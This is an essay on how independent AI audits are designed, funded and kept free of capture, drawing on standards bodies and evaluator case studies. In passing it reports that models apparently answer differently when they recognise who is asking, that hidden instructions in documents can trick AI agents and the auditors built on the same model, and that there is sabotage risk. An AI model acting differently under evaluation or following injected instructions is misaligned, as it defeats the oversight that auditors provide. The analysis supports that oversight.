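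Volkswagen's diesel cars for years passed the official American emissions tests, which were done in laboratories with the car's wheels turning on rollers. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable emissions-measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The same Volkswagens had passed in a California government laboratory.

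Volkswagen's software recognized laboratory tests, partly from the movements of the steering wheel, and turned up the emissions controls. The company admitted this to regulators in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A second laboratory running the same test would have passed them all, however honest it was. Testing the cars on the road exposed the cheating because it removed the signals the software used to recognize a test.

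AI models can pick up such signals without anyone programming them to. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Transluce researchers found that models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. They gave models the same tasks but changed the name and email address in the text that introduced the user, using four groups of 70 identities. In a newsletter summary, *Models Notice Who Is Asking*, highlearningrate (2026) reports that the researchers tested 24 models on four tasks, and that answers showed small but statistically significant differences when the user appeared to be a famous person in AI. These differences often remained when the model's reasoning didn't mention recognizing the user.

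Nothing in this suggests deliberate cheating like Volkswagen's, but a second evaluator with an equally recognizable name might get the same misleading result as the first. The backcheck should repeat some tests from accounts that look like ordinary customers' and compare the answers with those given to accounts under the auditor's own name. The auditor needs both kinds of account because using only the disguised ones would hide any difference.

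The checkers themselves can also share a weakness. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their mistakes are correlated, the chance is higher:

**chance both miss = a × b + r × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))**

Here a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of faults. Out of 100 faults, the first checker misses 20. An independent second checker would catch 16 of those, but the correlated one catches only 8 for the same fee.

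Auditors increasingly use AI models for part of their checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an auditor who relies on the same model as the audited system will tend to miss whatever that system misses. For example, hidden instructions in an invoice that trick a company's AI agent may well trick an auditing agent built on the same model. Adding more auditors that use the same model doesn't help much. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth less than two independent auditors.

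Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence would be to alter. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get a 0 if it ran the audited company's own model on records that the audited system wrote about itself. If the auditor or the company won't disclose which models it uses, the technology grade can't rise above 1.

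Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much each kind of independence might help. When hidden instructions cause a fault that the audited system misses, an outside firm using the same model family would find and report it 8.9% of the time. A company's internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records would do so 51.6% of the time. These figures follow from assumptions they chose, including a very high overlap between models of the same family, so they don't measure real audits. The comparison is still a reason not to spend the whole budget on making the auditor financially independent and then let it use the developer's own model.

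Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges were scoring text rather than auditing companies, so the number may not carry over to audits. Human programmers have the same problem. In a classic experiment, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

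A second check is most useful when it works differently from the first. If an AI model has read 10,000 of a developer's internal messages and found no sign of hidden training runs, a second model rereading them could miss any clues the first one missed. An engineer could instead compare the data center's electricity and chip use with the training runs the developer reported. That check also has blind spots, but they are unlikely to be the same ones.

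## Setting the criteria and paying for the standards body

Two auditors can use completely different methods and still both test a model against criteria that its developer chose. Suppose a developer calls its model safe if it gives usable answers to fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. An auditor sends 1,000 such requests once each, gets 20 usable answers and passes the model at 2%. But a real attacker could send each request ten times. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, about 18% of the requests would succeed within ten attempts, and the model would fail. The auditor can report every number honestly and still mislead people, because the developer decided that only the first attempt counts.

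AI auditors and their clients usually set the criteria together. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she helps the client "define good" in every project. For a car company worried that an AI assistant might distract drivers, her team had to invent the test. A test made this way can fit the product well, but nobody can compare its result with another auditor's.

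ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for checking things other than past accounts, requires them to turn down a job that lacks suitable criteria, meaning criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The developer's 5% rule would probably fail on completeness. The standard also distinguishes the party that commissions the check from the party responsible for what the auditor examines, as BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains.

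Researchers disagree somewhat about who should write the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own instead of validating the company's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that those who set the rules shouldn't apply them. Both aims can mostly be met if a standards body decides which questions every audit must answer and the auditor designs the tests. For example, the standard could require results after ten attempts, while the auditor keeps the requests secret.

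### How ISO makes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. A new standard usually takes about three years:

1. **Proposal.** A national body or a committee suggests a standard. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must agree, and at least four or five must promise to send experts.
2. **Committee.** A working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until no important group still firmly objects.
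3. **Ballot.** National bodies have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions don't count. If the draft needs technical changes, a second ballot follows.
4. **Publication.** ISO and its national members sell the document.
5. **Revision.** At least every five years, members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

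ISO's process is too slow for AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker showing that leading labs release a model about every two months on average. A typical lab would therefore release about 18 models while ISO wrote the standard and another 30 before the first compulsory review.

### How standards bodies earn their living

ASTM International, an American body, has more than 12,000 standards on subjects from steel to playgrounds. It takes in over $100 million a year, mostly from selling documents. Individual membership costs only about $100 a year, so the people who buy the documents are in effect paying for a process that is cheap to join. ISO's central office relies more on dues from its national members, which provide roughly half its income. Most of the rest comes from sales and royalties.

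Certification can bring in far more. BSI's revenue is more than £500 million a year, mostly from services such as certification, testing and training. Like Underwriters Laboratories, it publishes standards and checks companies against them. This gives it a steady income and a reason to write standards that many companies will pay to be certified against.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, gives its documents away and gets part of its funding from the Internet Society, a nonprofit whose subsidiary runs the registry for web addresses ending in .org. The registry has more than ten million addresses at a wholesale price of about $10 a year each. That brings in roughly $100 million a year, and the surplus supports the society. The people who pay for the addresses have no particular interest in what the standards contain. But in 2019 the Internet Society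 agreed to sell the registry to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. ICANN, which oversees internet addresses, blocked the sale in 2020 after protests from nonprofits that use .org.

### Two rulings on free access

Selling standards is hard to defend when a law requires people to follow them. Public.Resource.Org, a small American nonprofit, bought standards that US laws refer to and posted them online. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement in 2013.

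In September 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting these standards without charge was fair use. The standards bodies had argued that free copies would destroy their sales, but after years of free posting they had little evidence of losses, probably because laws often refer to old editions while professionals buy the latest one. The ruling covered noncommercial copying, but in October 2024 a judge in Pennsylvania also refused to order UpCodes, a for-profit company, to take down ASTM standards while ASTM's lawsuit against it continued. Standards bodies have since backed a bill in Congress, the Pro Codes Act, that would protect their copyright if they let the public read the standards free online.

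The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result on different grounds in March 2024. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The court held that such "harmonised" standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the commercial harm. It didn't decide whether copyright protects the standards. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, then went to court to stop the Commission from releasing documents that contain their material.

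Neither ruling has bankrupted a standards body, and purely voluntary standards remain as easy to sell as before. But criteria for AI audits are likely to end up in laws, so a new standards body shouldn't plan to fund itself by selling them.

### Who sends the experts

ISO doesn't pay the experts who write its standards, so their employers usually do. Suppose committee work takes an expert 30 days a year at $1,000 a day, plus four trips at $3,000 each. That comes to $42,000 a year, or $126,000 for a three-year project. A large AI developer could easily afford to send five people, while a consumer group with ten employees might struggle to send one. The European Union pays some consumer, environmental and labor groups to take part in its standards committees, but those groups can't vote.

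A company can also influence the vote on a standard. In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry group, approved the file format of Microsoft Office and submitted it to ISO and the IEC for fast-track approval. The text was more than 6,000 pages long, and national bodies had five months to study it before voting. Microsoft had a lot at stake because governments were beginning to demand open formats, and ISO had already approved a rival one backed by IBM and Sun.

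In Sweden, about 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it voted. A Microsoft employee had suggested to partners that they would get marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft called this a mistake and said it had told the partners so. The Swedish institute annulled the vote because one company had voted twice. Several countries also became participating members of the international committee just before the ballot, which gave their votes more weight.

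| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favor | At least 67% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% (24 of 32) |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% (10 of 71) |

The format therefore failed at first, despite the recruiting. National bodies sent thousands of comments, Ecma revised the text, and enough countries changed their votes that it passed. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. Microsoft's opponents lobbied hard too, so it's hard to say how much the new voters mattered. The outgoing head of one working group complained that many of the new members then ignored other ballots, which failed because too few countries had voted.

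Outsiders often don't know enough to write a workable standard, as companies usually point out when people complain about capture. Few people outside Microsoft could have documented how Office stores a spreadsheet, and few people outside AI developers have seen how those companies monitor their internal models. Companies are also more likely to follow rules they helped write, and rivals can catch each other's tricks, as IBM tried to do. But rivalry may be a weaker check on AI audits than on file formats, because developers might all prefer an easy audit, whereas software rivals disagree about whose format should win. A standards body can get developers' knowledge by asking for detailed comments and publishing them, without giving developers a vote on the pass mark.

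Developers are already supplying much of the expertise. NIST, the US measurement agency, set out a first draft of a standard for testing AI in its *Outline*. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, replied by recommending a separate appendix on the most advanced general-purpose models and offering four of its own reports as material (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025)). One report covers outside assessments, which the Forum's member companies use ["where appropriate"](S7).

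### Delays in Europe

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards were due by August 2025 but had slipped to 2026. Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, which works on AI standards, blames the breadth of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement in one of Europe's largest committees. Parts of the law also cover matters that no international standard had dealt with.

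In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to let a small group of "already-active experts" finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). A small group can write faster, but experts who are already active tend to be those whose employers could afford to send them. Smith describes heated arguments among the hundreds of experts about working methods and who may take part. The European Ombudsman also has a file on a complainant who questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts.

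After each standard is published, the European Commission still has to check it against the AI Act before it gains legal effect, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and AEF-1

ISO and the IEC have moved faster on a narrower subject, the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes such a system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, including the competence of their auditors, which helps rule out unqualified certifiers. But a company can have well-run procedures and a dangerous model, so certifying its management system can't replace testing the model itself.

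AEF-1 is closer to what a frontier audit needs. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025 (Transluce's *Governance*). The lead author, Conrad Stosz, heads governance at Transluce and was previously acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His co-authors include staff of METR, SecureBio and AVERI, the institute Brundage runs.

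- **Access:** Kalkar and colleagues draw on AEF-1 for the points that evaluators may need to see a system's intermediate states, as well as its final answers, and that developers often give them too little time.
- **Payment:** The developer may not have financial or organizational control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts:** Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts. Anyone who owns shares directly in the evaluated company, or has an immediate family member who does, must step aside.

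The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for more when evaluators work inside AI companies. It says they should have the same access as highly privileged employees, no other significant business with the company, no payment that depends on their findings, and funding that continues if the findings are unflattering.

The letter cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. People from all three helped write it, so their adoption is weak evidence that other evaluators or the developers will accept it.

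In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the critic Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 asks whether evaluators currently work for the developer, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. He reports that the answer in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job there. METR disclosed those talks itself, so readers could at least take them into account. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

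A competitor's money can also cause a conflict. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

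The Forum could fix these gaps in a page or two. The small size of the field will be harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's 12 members share funders and that people move between them and the AI industry. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a "monoculture" of evaluators and developers who think alike about risk. People with other backgrounds, such as hospital safety inspectors or financial auditors, could help by voting on new versions of AEF-1.

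### Who will keep AEF-1 current

A standard for AI audits needs permanent staff, because volunteers tend to lose interest after the first version. An upkeep budget of $2 million a year, for example, would pay for four employees at $250,000 each, 20 outside experts for 20 days each at $1,500 a day, and $400,000 for meetings, legal advice and trials of new tests.

| Source of $2 million a year | What it would take | Main problem |
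|---|---|---|
| Selling the standard at $200 | 10,000 copies a year | Very few organizations audit frontier AI |
| Dues from the Forum's 12 members | About $167,000 each | Small nonprofits would struggle to pay |
| Accrediting auditors at $20,000 each | 100 auditors a year | The body earns more if it accepts weak auditors |
| An endowment that pays out 4% a year | $50 million | Someone has to give the money first |
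| A share of a $50 million audit levy | 4% of the levy | Developers may expect a say in the text |

Governments could do some of the work. A network of government AI institutes finished its first best-practice guide for outside evaluators in July 2026 (AISI, 2026). But NIST doesn't expect to maintain its testing standard after drafting it, so someone else will have to pay for revisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. That body could also maintain their standards.

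The levy is the best of these sources, because it lets everyone read the standard for free and doesn't reward the standards body for accrediting more auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their pooled fund for shared methods, but they would distribute it as time-limited grants, which suit developing a new test better than permanent upkeep. A fixed share of the levy would be a safer way to fund that upkeep. Developers could comment on drafts but not vote on them, and the standards body would pay outside experts for their time and travel.

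With paid staff, the standards body could revise its technical criteria every six months, a period in which a typical leading lab releases about three models. It could revise its rules on payment and conflicts of interest less often, since the ways to influence an auditor change much more slowly than the models do.

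## Judging how AI evaluators are funded today

An AI evaluator can meet every condition in AEF-1 and still depend heavily on one developer, because developers can help or hurt it in ways that never appear as income. Outsiders can often find this dependence in the evaluator's own documents, but they usually have to combine information from several of them.

### Reading an evaluator's documents

Judging an evaluator's funding starts with its income by source. Anyone can read US charities' annual tax returns, but the public versions usually leave out donors' names, so the evaluator's website is the better place to find them. METR names 17 donors or groups of donors on its website, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations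 from employees of frontier developers.

The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on its largest donor. METR's income has grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project raised about $17 million for METR, and its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. If one donor had promised $30 million of that $71 million, its share would be 42%, well above the suggested limit of 25%.

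The source of the donors' money also matters. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, took part in the same round. Both support METR through these organizations. Investing in Anthropic doesn't make them lenient towards it, and Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for many years. But a crash in AI shares could reduce several donations at once, so these donors count as one funder when METR sets its reserve.

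Free computing is easy to miss as a source of funding because no money changes hands. Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text, and METR uses "significant free tokens" from the companies it evaluates. If an evaluator has $10 million in cash income, none of it from developers, and one developer gives it tokens worth $3 million, that developer provides 23% of its resources. Another donor could pay for tokens for a public model, but only the developer can supply them for an unreleased one.

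An evaluator can have a conflict of interest when its staff own shares in a developer, or when a developer and its investors own shares in the evaluator. Business contracts can matter as much as shares, and Fathom reports that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less impartial.

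The contract terms often appear in a footnote or a short note on independence. The most useful ones cover who can edit or delay the report and whether the evaluator can disclose that the company removed something. Staff moves are harder to trace in documents like these.

### Nine evaluators compared

| Evaluator | Main source of money | Money or free resources from developers | Main pressure to watch |
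|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free tokens, but no money | Access to unreleased models |
| Apollo Research | Grants at first, with a growing commercial side | Access to unreleased models | Developers as customers |
| Transluce | Donations | Access for some projects | Its largest donors, and their shares in AI companies |
| AVERI | Donations: $7.5 million by January 2026, towards a goal of $13 million | Gifts from current and former AI company employees | Donors who work in or sell services to the industry |
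| Epoch AI | Grants, for years mostly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Who owns the tests it writes |
| Irregular | Fees, plus $80 million from investors announced in September 2025 | Developers are customers | Repeat business, and investors' stakes in developers |
| Accenture | Consulting fees | A joint evaluation programme with Anthropic | Its business helping clients use Claude |
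| UK AI Security Institute | Taxes, about £66 million a year | Developers help fund one research programme | The government's wish to attract AI companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxes, up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year | Free access under voluntary agreements | The government's wish to promote American AI |

AVERI and METR have opposite policies on donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Kahn reported at AVERI's launch that it accepted money from non-executive staff, whom Brundage described as people who wanted more accountability. He may well be right about their motives, but METR's ban is easier for an outsider to check because nobody has to judge why an employee gave. AVERI's need for the money is understandable, since its $13 million goal was for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year.

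AIUC, another of AVERI's donors, could profit if audits become compulsory. AVERI promotes auditing but does not audit companies itself, so this donation is a smaller problem than it would be for METR.

Irregular tests models' hacking abilities and security for several leading developers. Sequoia, which co-led Irregular's 2025 investment round, also owns shares in OpenAI. A harsh report on OpenAI could therefore lose Irregular a customer and lower the value of Sequoia's OpenAI shares.

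The two government institutes don't need fees, but developers still have some influence over them. In July 2025 the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI later added £5.6 million. This money pays outside researchers rather than the institute's testers, so the conflict of interest is mild. The UK government also signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 on matters such as using AI in public services, which gives ministers more reason to want good relations with the companies the institute tests.

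On these figures, the American institute had about an eighth of the British one's funding. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The results may be accurate, but a report that embarrassed an American company would have been a better test of the institute's independence. DeepSeek also couldn't prevent the evaluation, because anyone can download its models.

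### Access as leverage

METR depends much more on some developers' cooperation than on others'. Between March and early November 2026, it published twelve reviews or tests that each covered one company's models or systems. Eight are listed on its *Updates* page and four appear elsewhere on its site. Nine of the twelve concern Anthropic and three concern OpenAI. Anthropic pays METR nothing, but it could stop up to three quarters of this work by refusing to show METR its next models.

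Suppose an evaluator thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing a company's cooperation by 20 percentage points. If that company accounts for 75% of the evaluator's work, the expected loss from the report is 15% of its work. If the evaluator split its work equally among six developers, the expected loss would be about 3%. An evaluator can calculate its access concentration in the same way as its funder concentration, and should try to reduce both.

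Anthropic's large share is also partly to its credit, since it gives METR access more often than most developers do. A company that refuses every request avoids critical reviews, and readers may notice the problems reported at an open company more than the lack of reviews of a closed one. An annual list of companies that refused access would make refusal more embarrassing.

METR doesn't seem to have lost access to Anthropic so far by criticizing it. METR faulted the company's February risk report in May 2026, and by August METR staff were working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they stayed for 11 weeks, did the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held around 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which is a lot by the standards of AI evaluation but little for a company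 of Anthropic's size.

### What the published evaluations reveal about redaction and timing

An evaluator's rights can vary widely between projects. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR had ten business days to run its own tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

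Two months later, the terms were better for the assessment based on those 11 weeks inside the company. Anthropic could remove non-public information but could not rewrite METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any findings depended on the removed information. The related assessment has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR reports that Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

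That reason is plausible but also convenient, because almost any informative detail about how a company builds its models could help a rival. Someone who has seen the whole document can judge whether the reason fits each deletion. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, and assessed the scope of the deletions and Anthropic's reasons for them, among other things. A second evaluator could do the same for METR's reports.

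Redactions can be harmless. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that OpenAI's review was reasonable for a report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. A list like this is still more useful to readers than a general promise that the redactions were minor.

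Evaluators may not have enough time or enough hard tests before a model's release. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 difficult software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. The model did too well on them for METR to find one, so METR relied partly on the general trend and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

A thorough review may come too late to affect a decision. METR's November review covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks after July 15, after METR had published tests of two newer Claude models. An evaluator could shorten the delay by publishing its conclusion first and the supporting evidence once it and the company have agreed on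 redactions.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organization, released in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch acknowledged in a note added to its paper that OpenAI had supported the project.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, reported that six of them told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have contributed if they had known.

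Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had done its own test.

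In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had used a model with more computing power per problem and a different set of problems, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But buyers who relied on the 25% figure would have expected a better product than the one OpenAI released.

Holding back some solutions is a good idea, but 50 problems are enough to detect only a large difference. A score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. If a model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 18% of the hidden ones, chance alone could explain the gap.

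Epoch's secrecy about OpenAI's payment did more harm than the payment itself. If Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's role from the start, the mathematicians could have declined to take part and readers could have treated the first scores with caution. An evaluator should refuse any contract that prevents it from naming its funder, even for a few weeks.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena lets users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, then ranks the models by those votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as an academic project, and AI companies began quoting its rankings in their advertising.

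In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of about two million of these comparisons. They found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around 20% of the data from users' votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. Training on this data could substantially improve a model's results on similar questions.

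This is verdict shopping with 27 attempts. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, which is often more than the gap between neighbouring models near the top. The versions did differ, so some of the winner's lead would have been real. New votes after the release would also gradually correct the error, but only after the company had received its launch-day publicity.

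Chatbot Arena's operators said that the study contained factual errors and that every developer could submit models for private testing. They argued that a company doesn't treat others unfairly by submitting more versions. This is a reasonable defence of the developers, but it only weakly supports the ranking, because readers didn't know how many versions each company had tried. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models were on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the result. Their figure for Meta is easier to trust than their simulations because it comes from counting versions.

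Meta's Llama 4 caused a separate dispute the same month. An experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the public couldn't download it. The ordinary version later ranked 32nd. Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

The project became a company, LMArena, that spring and raised $100 million in May 2025. In September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and reported sales at a rate of $30 million a year. Its customers included OpenAI and Google, which it also ranks. Andreessen Horowitz, one of its main investors, also owns shares in OpenAI.

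LMArena now publishes rankings and runs private tests for the companies it ranks, the same combination that caused trouble at NSS Labs. It has much more money than NSS Labs did, so a single lawsuit is less likely to ruin it. It could reassure readers by publishing each developer's share of its revenue and the number of private versions behind every ranking.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI mainly sells human-written training data to AI developers, but it also publishes model rankings and helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose Scale as its first outside evaluator. Four months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI.

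Scale AI replied that it remained independent and that Meta would not get access to other customers' data. Meta's shares also carried no voting rights. Customers weren't convinced. Reuters reported within days that Google, which had planned to pay Scale AI about $200 million that year, was preparing to leave. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale AI. In July Scale AI laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, although its new chief executive also blamed hiring too quickly.

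Google was worried that Meta might learn what Google was working on, which is a separate concern from biased rankings. An evaluator that has seen rivals' unreleased models holds similar secrets, so it could lose most of its access as soon as one developer buys a large stake. An evaluator that is worth more when Meta does well also has a conflict of interest, even if Meta can't choose its directors.

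### Developers that buy their testers

AI developers have also bought or hired away several smaller companies that make testing tools.

- **Context.ai:** The team behind this tool for analyzing how well AI products work joined OpenAI in April 2025.
- **Humanloop:** Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of this London company in August 2025. Humanloop, which helped businesses test their AI applications, closed its service the next month.
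- **Promptfoo:** OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying this company, whose software attacks AI applications to find security weaknesses.

These purchases may well make the developers' products safer. OpenAI said it would keep maintaining Promptfoo's open-source software, and others can copy and maintain the code if it stops. Publishing assessments for outsiders was not the main work of any of the three, so the public lost less than it would if a developer bought METR. But customers who use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's now get the tool from OpenAI.

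Hiring away an evaluator's team can do as much damage as buying the evaluator, and it is harder to prevent. Even a charity, which has no shares to sell, can lose its specialists all at once. An evaluator can at least own its tests and records outright, keep written instructions for its methods, and promise customers notice and a copy of their data before any sale. Its funders could also require that the tests become public or pass to another evaluator if it closes or a developer takes it over.

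### Small projects that stopped

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, a website that graded AI companies on their safety practices using mostly public information. Developers had almost no way to put pressure on it because it needed very little money and no access to confidential information. Cheap projects like this avoid relying on a few funders, but they depend on a single employee. AI Lab Watch relied on one person being willing to keep reading long company documents and updating the grades, and it has since stopped.

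Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gave a different reason for closing its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models. Its organizers said that the tests were becoming obsolete as models changed, and that continuing the rankings could encourage developers to improve the wrong things. Closing an outdated test is better than publishing misleading scores, but an evaluator that earns money from its rankings would have found that decision harder.

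### Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down improvements in their models so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

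Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require them to do the same. Krywko reports that the evaluators would get about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

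Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, objected to including any right to redact in a first proposal, saying "you've already lost the game in terms of safety." That seems too strong, since an evaluator that published instructions for stealing a model would make things worse. Edwards, the law professor, said redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An unfavorable finding may depend on proprietary evidence, and someone has to decide whether the right to redact or the protection for unfavorable findings applies. If Anthropic decides, that protection depends on its good faith. An outside arbitrator with permission to see the full report could settle such disputes within a few days.

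Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be policing itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that commitment two weeks before the White House accord on outside auditors. Calling the access permanent is optimistic because the commitment is voluntary, and even Meta's contracts with its fact-checkers didn't last.

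Chiodo and Edwards also fear cultural capture. Amodei cited as a precedent bank supervision, in which some government supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Its record gives the critics some support. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks.

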